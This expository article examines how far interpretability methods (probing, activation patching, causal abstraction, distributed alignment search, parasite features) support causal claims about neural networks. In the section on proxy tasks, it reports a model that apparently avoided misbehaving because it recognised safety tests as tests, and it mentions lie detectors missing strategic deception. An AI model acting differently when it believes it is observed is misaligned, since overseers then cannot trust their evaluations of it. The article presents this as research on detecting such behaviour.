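On rung one, a researcher records activations while the model refuses some prompts and answers others, then trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell refusals from answers. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about refusal, but the model may not use it. An earlier layer could encode a confounder, something else that affects both these activations and the refusal. Joshi and colleagues cite a case with BERT, a 2018 language model. Probes could identify parts of speech from its activations with over 97% accuracy, but when other researchers removed the information the probes relied on,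 BERT predicted words almost as well as before.

On rung two, the researcher changes the activations and compares how often the model refuses with and without the change. A difference shows that the change affects refusal on the prompts tested. Changing other activations might have the same effect, and the result might not hold for new kinds of prompt.

At rung three, the researcher asks what change to the model's activations would have made it refuse a particular harmful request that it had complied with. The answer applies only to that prompt.

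Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot audit of 186 claims from 50 papers to see how often claims are worded more strongly than the methods support. For each claim, they coded the rung that the method can reach and the rung that the wording implies. The wording implied a higher rung in 53.5% of the claims they could score, or 47% if one excuses conventional phrases such as "the circuit", which taken literally implies that there is only one.

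These percentages are uncertain. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the original coding under human oversight, and seven models, including Claude, then repeated it. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.66 for the method's rung and 0.56 for the wording's rung, against a preset target of 0.6. Alpha was 0.11 for the annotators' confidence in their own coding. The share of claims coded as overstated ranged from 34% to 66% across models.

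The audit's documents are also inconsistent about the word "encodes". The codebook puts it on rung three, so a probing paper that uses the word scores a gap of two rungs. Joshi and colleagues' checklist for authors puts "X encodes Y" on rung one, which would leave no gap. The audit is better evidence that the field has no settled meaning for such words than that half the field's claims are overstated. Joshi and colleagues also warn against using the figure to call the findings untrustworthy.

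### Can anyone check a counterfactual about a network?

Vig and colleagues say that the basic problem of causal inference does not apply to a network, because one can observe the same input under any intervention. Joshi and colleagues call counterfactual claims about networks "largely unverifiable". Which view is right depends on the kind of claim.

Vig and colleagues are right about claims that concern a single forward pass, in which the model computes its next-word probabilities. Joshi and colleagues take a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and ask what it would have output if layer 5 had held the activations it has for "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's procedure for answering such questions is to infer the background factors, intervene, and predict. Joshi and colleagues argue that patching only intervenes and lacks the structural model that the other two steps need,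 but the network is that model. Its weights and input determine every activation, so there is nothing left to infer, and rerunning it with the patch gives the counterfactual probabilities, up to rounding error. The same goes for whether a component is necessary on a particular prompt, which Joshi and colleagues also place on rung three, because one can switch the component off and rerun the prompt.

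Chat models usually pick each word at random according to the probabilities they compute, which adds a background factor. As an invented example that treats refusal as one random choice, suppose a model refuses a prompt in 30% of runs, and in 50% after a change to its activations. In one run without the change, it complied. Anyone who saved the random seed can replay that run with the change to see whether the model would have refused. Without the seed, the probability that it would have refused is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, if the replay would have used the same random number, and 0.5 if it would have drawn a new one. These are the same figures as for the hospital's untreated patient, but here one can determine which applies by specifying the replay and reading the sampling code.

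Joshi and colleagues are most convincing about claims that involve human concepts, such as the claim that the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful. To test that claim, a researcher has to know which activations amount to recognising harm, and rerunning the network does not reveal that. If harmful requests in the data tend to be about certain topics, a patch meant to change perceived harm may also change the perceived topic. The rerun correctly shows what the patch does, but the researcher may be wrong to describe the patch as changing only perceived harm.

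### States the network never reaches by itself

Even if the description is correct, patching can create combinations of activations that no input produces, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose two activations always stay within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first from the state (1, 0) and the second from the state (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Similarly, treating everyone in the hospital example might exhaust the staff and change how patients recover. In a network, however, the mechanisms stay the same but receive inputs they never normally get.

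Grant and colleagues tested three common intervention methods on Llama models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The first adds the average difference between two conditions to the activations, the second replaces activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction (an approximation built from a few learned features), and the third swaps learned combinations of activations between runs. They compared altered and natural activations using the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far one cloud of points must move to match another. With all three methods, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other.

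Some of this divergence is harmless because it doesn't affect later layers. Grant and colleagues built a small network to show how it can mislead researchers. The network outputs "A" if any of three hidden units is active, and the third unit is inactive on every natural input. Adding the average difference between the A and B states to one of the B states produces "A", but only the third unit is active. The experiment therefore seems to confirm a theory about how the network recognises A, even though the network never uses that unit on natural inputs.

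Grant and colleagues propose a remedy for methods that learn which combinations of activations to swap. They add a penalty, the counterfactual latent loss, that pulls each altered state towards the average of natural states with the intended properties. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without reducing accuracy. On an artificial task, training with the penalty alone cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned swaps transferred better to new classes. But the penalty reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and they say they have no general way to tell the two apart.

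Distance from a model's natural states is a poor guide to whether an intervention is harmful. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models that were inactive on all the test prompts. Because they had planted the pathways, they knew exactly which successful interventions depended on them. They tested how well two standard distance measures identified these false successes, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On one task, choosing "he" or "she" after prompts such as "The king from Paris said that", the measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the false successes tended to lie closer to natural states than the genuine ones did.

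This is a problem for simple safeguards. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) flags a patch as suspect if it produces activations far from the usual ones and has a large effect. But Liu and Chen found its distance measure, Mahalanobis distance, inconsistent across models and tasks, and a genuinely successful patch also has a large effect. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses a better control. Its interventions at one position in the text changed the confidence that a model expressed, while interventions at the next position disturbed the activations about as much but had a markedly different effect. General disruption therefore cannot explain the result, although a hidden pathway specific to the first position still could.

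After a patch, Liu and Chen's test keeps each later neuron within the range it normally has when the unpatched network gives the same answer, then measures how much the preference for that answer shrinks. The test works well when a hidden pathway pushes individual neurons out of range, but is unreliable when only their combination is unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range activity. In Qwen2.5-7B the figure was about 30% for one grammar task, but only when Liu and Chen barred the search from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. In models with planted pathways, searches trained to produce a given output found and used those pathways. On the pronoun task, 81–100% of these searches' successes came mainly through pathways of the kind the test can detect. A result from an optimised search therefore needs more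 checking than one from a plain swap between two prompts.

### Whether it is enough that a method works

Researchers at Google DeepMind have largely given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They propose judging interpretability by proxy tasks, which are measurable problems on today's models that stand in for a larger goal. Their main example is a safety test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in none of the tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from its activations, it misbehaved in about 8%. The intervention was useful even though the researchers had only a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model.

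Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out internal explanations that would pass the proxy but fail at the real goal. They cite sparse autoencoder probes that worked on their training distribution but failed on others. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* adds that mechanistic understanding can make it much easier to work out what is going on.

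The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Google DeepMind's team also found that sparse autoencoder probes generalised poorly, and says proxy tasks exposed the problem. It warns that a lie detector tuned to explicit admissions would score very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception, and it advises testing on different distributions. Proxy tasks are a good way to choose between methods, but a safety case for a future model needs a reason to expect the same method to work on that model.

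The Sonnet example needs such a reason even for the model tested. The 8% might be misbehaviour that the model had been suppressing because it recognised the tests, or the intervention might have caused some of it. Google DeepMind's team calls such side effects a core difficulty in this kind of work, and a higher score on the proxy task cannot by itself rule them out.

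## The hierarchical equality task: does a network carry out a given algorithm?

Activation patching can show that certain activations affect a network's output. A more ambitious claim is that the network carries out a particular algorithm, with a group of activations corresponding to each intermediate step. Researchers often test such claims on the hierarchical equality task. The input is two pairs of objects. The answer is True if the objects match within both pairs or differ within both pairs, and False otherwise. For example, two triangles followed by two squares give True because the objects in each pair match. A triangle and a square followed by a square and a pentagon also give True, because the objects in each pair differ.

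The task comes from psychology. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) note that humans and chimpanzees can do it, that pigeons have not managed it, and that some researchers doubted whether neural networks could learn such tasks in a general form.

The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables. Y1 is True if the first pair is equal, Y2 is True if the second pair is equal, and the output is True if Y1 and Y2 have the same value. A network that always answers correctly may not use this algorithm. Three shapes give only 81 possible inputs, so the network could have memorised the answers.

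### Swapping Y1

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) compares a network with an algorithm by making the same change to both. The method takes a base input and a source input, and computes what the algorithm would output for the base input if Y1 had the value it has for the source input.

| | Y1 | Y2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: triangle, triangle, triangle, square | True | False | False |
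| Source: square, triangle, triangle, triangle | False | True | False |
| Base with Y1 from the source | False | False | True |

To make the same swap in the network, a researcher needs an alignment map, which identifies the activations, or combinations of them, that stand for Y1. The researcher patches those activations from the source run into the base run and checks whether the output is True. This paired experiment is called an interchange intervention. Here both inputs give False on their own, so the network cannot pass by repeating the answer from either run.

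Geiger and colleagues hand-built a network that passes the test. In a simplified version, a triangle is 1, a square is 2 and a pentagon is 3. The first layer computes the gap within each pair, d1 and d2. The later layers compute |d1 − d2| − 0.99(d1 + d2), and the network outputs True if the result is zero or less. For the base input, d1 = 0 and d2 = 1, so the result is 0.01 and the output is False. Replacing d1 with its value from the source input, 1, gives 0 − 1.98 = −1.98, so the output becomes True. The alignment map takes a gap of 0 to mean "Y1 is True" and any nonzero gap to mean "Y1 is False".

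The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if every matching pair of interventions has matching results. In symbols, τ(L after i) = H after ω(i), where L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is an intervention on the network, ω translates i into an intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables.

Few trained networks match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the base and the source are always the same input, a swap changes nothing, and this measure is just ordinary input-output accuracy. The hand-built network scores 100% on all 6,561 combinations of base and source for each variable, and on all 531,441 combinations in which Y1 and Y2 come from two different sources.

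A network can answer every input correctly without carrying out the algorithm, as a circuit described by Geiger, Harding and Icard shows. The circuit has two internal activations, D1 and D2. D1 is 1 if the first pair is equal. D2 is the final answer, which the circuit computes from all four objects in one step and copies to the output. A probe would find Y1 in D1, but nothing later in the circuit uses D1. In the example above, swapping D1 therefore leaves the output at False, while the algorithm gives True after the matching swap of Y1. If half of all first pairs are equal, the circuit's output after a swap matches the algorithm's only 50% of the time.

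### Learning a rotation

In a trained network, a variable is usually spread over many activations, each of which also carries parts of other variables. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that outputs 1 if its inputs a and b are both 1. Its two neurons store the pair (a, b) rotated by 20 degrees. When a = 0 and b = 1, they hold 0.34 and 0.94, and when both inputs are 1, they hold 1.28 and 0.60. The last layer recovers a + b and outputs 1 if the sum is 2.

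Suppose we want to take a from the second input and keep b from the first. Swapping the first neuron's activation gives the pair 1.28 and 0.94. The recovered sum is then 2.20, so the network outputs 0 when it should output 1. If we instead rotate both pairs of activations back by 20 degrees, swap the first coordinate and undo the rotation, the sum is 2 and the output is 1.

Distributed alignment search finds a suitable rotation when nobody knows the angle:

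1. Choose a layer, and decide how many rotated coordinates will stand for each variable of the algorithm.
2. Run the network on a base and a source input, rotate both sets of activations, swap the coordinates for one variable, rotate back and let the network finish.
3. Compare the output with the algorithm's output after the same swap. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to make the algorithm's answer more likely, without changing the network's own weights.
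4. After many such examples, measure interchange intervention accuracy on new ones.

The method found Y1 and Y2 in a network trained on hierarchical equality. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, the researchers could not match the algorithm to groups of individual neurons, but they could match it after rotating the network's activations.

The operation do(X=x) cannot express a swap of this kind. Hard and soft interventions replace a neuron's entire mechanism, but a rotated coordinate is only part of each neuron's value, and the swap has to preserve the rest. Each neuron's new value must therefore depend on what its old mechanism would have produced. Geiger and colleagues define a more general intervention, called an interventional, as a function that takes the old mechanisms and returns new ones. To keep this manageable, they focus on sets of interventionals that combine as hard interventions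 do, so that changes to two different variables can be made in either order and a later change to the same variable overrides an earlier one.

This framework also covers most of the methods in the previous section. For example, when an input affects the output only through a mediator, the network matches an algorithm with three variables in a chain. Geiger and colleagues also use the framework to restate path patching (patching along chosen connections only), causal scrubbing, circuit analysis, concept erasure, sparse autoencoders and activation steering.

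### Any network, any algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction does not require the alignment map to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if researchers may use any invertible map within each layer, they can match any algorithm that solves a task to any network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
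- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information.
- From every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one activation to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The circuit with the unused activation D1 shows how this can happen. Suppose the map reads Y1 from D1 and counts Y2 as True whenever D1 and D2 are equal. This gives the correct Y2 on every input, because D2 holds the answer. In the base run, D1 is 1 and D2 is 0, so Y1 is True and Y2 is False. To make Y1 False and keep Y2 False, the map has to set D1 to 0 and D2 to 1. The circuit then copies D2 to its output, which becomes True, as the algorithm requires. Every other swap works too, because the map computes the new answer and writes it into D2.

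The general proof does the same on a larger scale. Different inputs produce different activations, so the activations in any layer identify the input. There are only countably many inputs, and a coordinate can be any real number, so a map can give each input its own number in every coordinate. After a swap, the swapped coordinates identify the source and the spare ones identify the base, and together they determine the algorithm's answer. The map's inverse then sends this mixture to a setting of the activations that makes the network give that answer. The third assumption ensures that there are enough such settings for each mixture to have its own.

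To test whether such maps can be learned, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with an invertible neural network. On hierarchical equality, they achieved over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on small, untrained networks with random weights. In trained networks, rotations had matched the algorithm much better in the first layer than in the third, which seemed to show where the network stored Y1 and Y2. The more flexible maps matched it nearly perfectly in every layer.

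They also used a name-prediction task, in which a model completes sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. On Pythia language models with random weights, the flexible maps reached 100%. These models cannot do the task, so they violate the theorem's fifth assumption, and the theorem does not cover this result. When nothing is swapped, the map and its inverse cancel out, so the untrained model still cannot do the task. The correct answers after a swap must therefore come from the map.

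The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that one can be learned from limited data or that a learned map will work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, accuracy on the test names was low. For a third algorithm, which copies the first object into an intermediate variable and does everything else in one step, accuracy stayed at around 50% with every type of map they tried.

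### Control and explanation

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised this problem decades ago, arguing that on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system carries out any computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the new theorem but keep the permissive definition as a minimal one, because even a contrived map lets a researcher control the network through the algorithm's variables. They argue that not every such match explains the network's behaviour, since a good explanation should help predict what the network will do on untried inputs. They discuss three ways to require more than the minimal definition does.

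One option is to restrict the maps, for instance to linear ones, on the grounds that later layers can easily read information stored in that form. Sutter and colleagues' results give this some support. As the largest Pythia model they tested learned the name task, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own, while the most flexible map was nearly perfect from the start. However, linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may have been learning part of the task too.

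Another is to test generalisation. A child who solves the equality task with shapes and faces by computing Y1 and Y2 should also be able to solve it with arrows that point up or down. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite research on a language model that judged whether a price lay between two others. Variables located with linear maps helped predict whether the model would still judge correctly when the currency changed to Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

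The last is to require that the map pick out parts the network itself uses. They call these "vehicles native to how the system works" and argue that only an algorithm implemented in such parts is likely to handle new inputs in the same way.

Geiger, Harding and Icard also say that the maps in the theorem are strikingly hard to learn. That is true for the algorithm that stayed at 50%, but flexible maps for the other tasks could be learned well enough to make untrained networks look competent.

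### A verb that agrees with gender

In November 2026, Sutter, Yao and colleagues showed in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can also produce false matches. A parasite feature combines two directions in a network's activations, one that separates the inputs into two groups and one that changes the output. These directions are unrelated in the network's normal computation.

They began with an algorithm that no competent model of English should follow, in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject a plural one, as in "The woman next to the counter are". A linear map can find it anyway, as in this invented example. Suppose g is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and has no effect on the verb. Let the verb be singular if n is negative and plural if n is positive. All the subjects are singular, so n is always −1. The map uses g as its first coordinate and n − g as its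 second, which gives (−1, 0) for a man. Replacing the first coordinate with a woman's gives (1, 0). To convert back, we add the coordinates, which gives n = 1 and makes the verb plural. The map has connected gender to the verb, much as the earlier one connected D1 to D2.

The experiments used maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They rotated the activations, applied an invertible linear transformation to two of the rotated coordinates, and swapped one of the two resulting coordinates. With these maps, gender strongly controlled the verb in Pythia-1b, a model that handles both gender and number agreement correctly. The effect was weaker with rotations alone.

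The second experiment used a more plausible algorithm, which adds two-digit numbers by carrying a one when the units add up to more than 9. If a model works this way, inserting the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 while it computes 27 + 64 should change its answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers had failed to find a carry variable in Llama 3.1-8B using rotations, but the experiment found an apparent one using the more flexible maps.

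Sutter, Yao and colleagues checked this by moving activations around the two-dimensional space that each map had identified and recording how the output changed. In both experiments, one direction separated the prompts and a perpendicular direction changed the output. For genuine subject-verb agreement in number, the prompts already lay in the regions that produce the matching verb, so a single direction could both separate the prompts and change the output.

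They also removed the two-dimensional space for carrying from Llama's activations. The model's accuracy at addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, whereas removing random spaces of the same size left it at 99.12% (±0.13 points). The drop is slightly more than chance variation would suggest, so the space may have a minor role, but Llama does not depend on it to carry. Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that later layers could have compensated for the loss. Llama may also store a real carry variable in a non-linear form.

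### Which replies survive

Restricting the maps helps less than it seemed to in 2025. Allowing only linear maps rules out the construction that matches every network to every algorithm, but still allows parasite features. Rotations did better in these experiments, though Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that rotations can also find parasite features under stricter conditions. Rotations also miss any variable that the network stores non-linearly.

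Tests on new inputs are good at detecting maps that have memorised their training examples, as the unfamiliar names did. They are weaker against parasite features, because a direction that separates men from women in one set of sentences will usually do so in another. Both maps in *Parasite Features* worked on held-out data. A stricter test is whether the algorithm predicts what the unaltered network does. This rules out the gender algorithm, because Pythia-1b does not normally write "the woman are", but it cannot rule out the carry algorithm, because Llama's sums are correct.

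The most defensible requirement is that the map identify what the network uses, and the carrying experiment shows how to test this. It is also the hardest requirement to state precisely. Sutter, Yao and colleagues say that defining when two directions operate independently in a network is "non-trivial", and offer only conditions that they think are generally sufficient.

A theorem from October 2026 makes part of the requirement precise. Two trained networks may store the same concept in the same block of coordinates but arrange it differently inside the block. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger proved which changes of representation are certain to preserve every causal abstraction built on a given set of blocks. These consist of any invertible change within each block, followed by any reordering of coordinates with the same possible values,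 provided that one tracks where each block's coordinates went. Any other change breaks at least one abstraction, although a particular one may survive. In a small experiment on synthetic data, they transferred interventions between separately trained models and approximately preserved the intended effects.

Their counterexample mixes two blocks of one bit each, x1 and x2. The new representation stores x2 unchanged but replaces x1 with a bit that is 1 when x1 and x2 differ. In this representation, setting x1 to 0 means copying the second bit into the first. The first bit's new value then depends on the network's current state, so this is no longer a hard intervention on one block. The maps that linked D1 to D2 and gender to the verb mix blocks in the same way. If a researcher had good reason to treat those quantities as separate blocks, allowing only changes within blocks would exclude both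 maps. But the theorem takes the blocks as given, so finding out which blocks a network uses still requires experiments on it.
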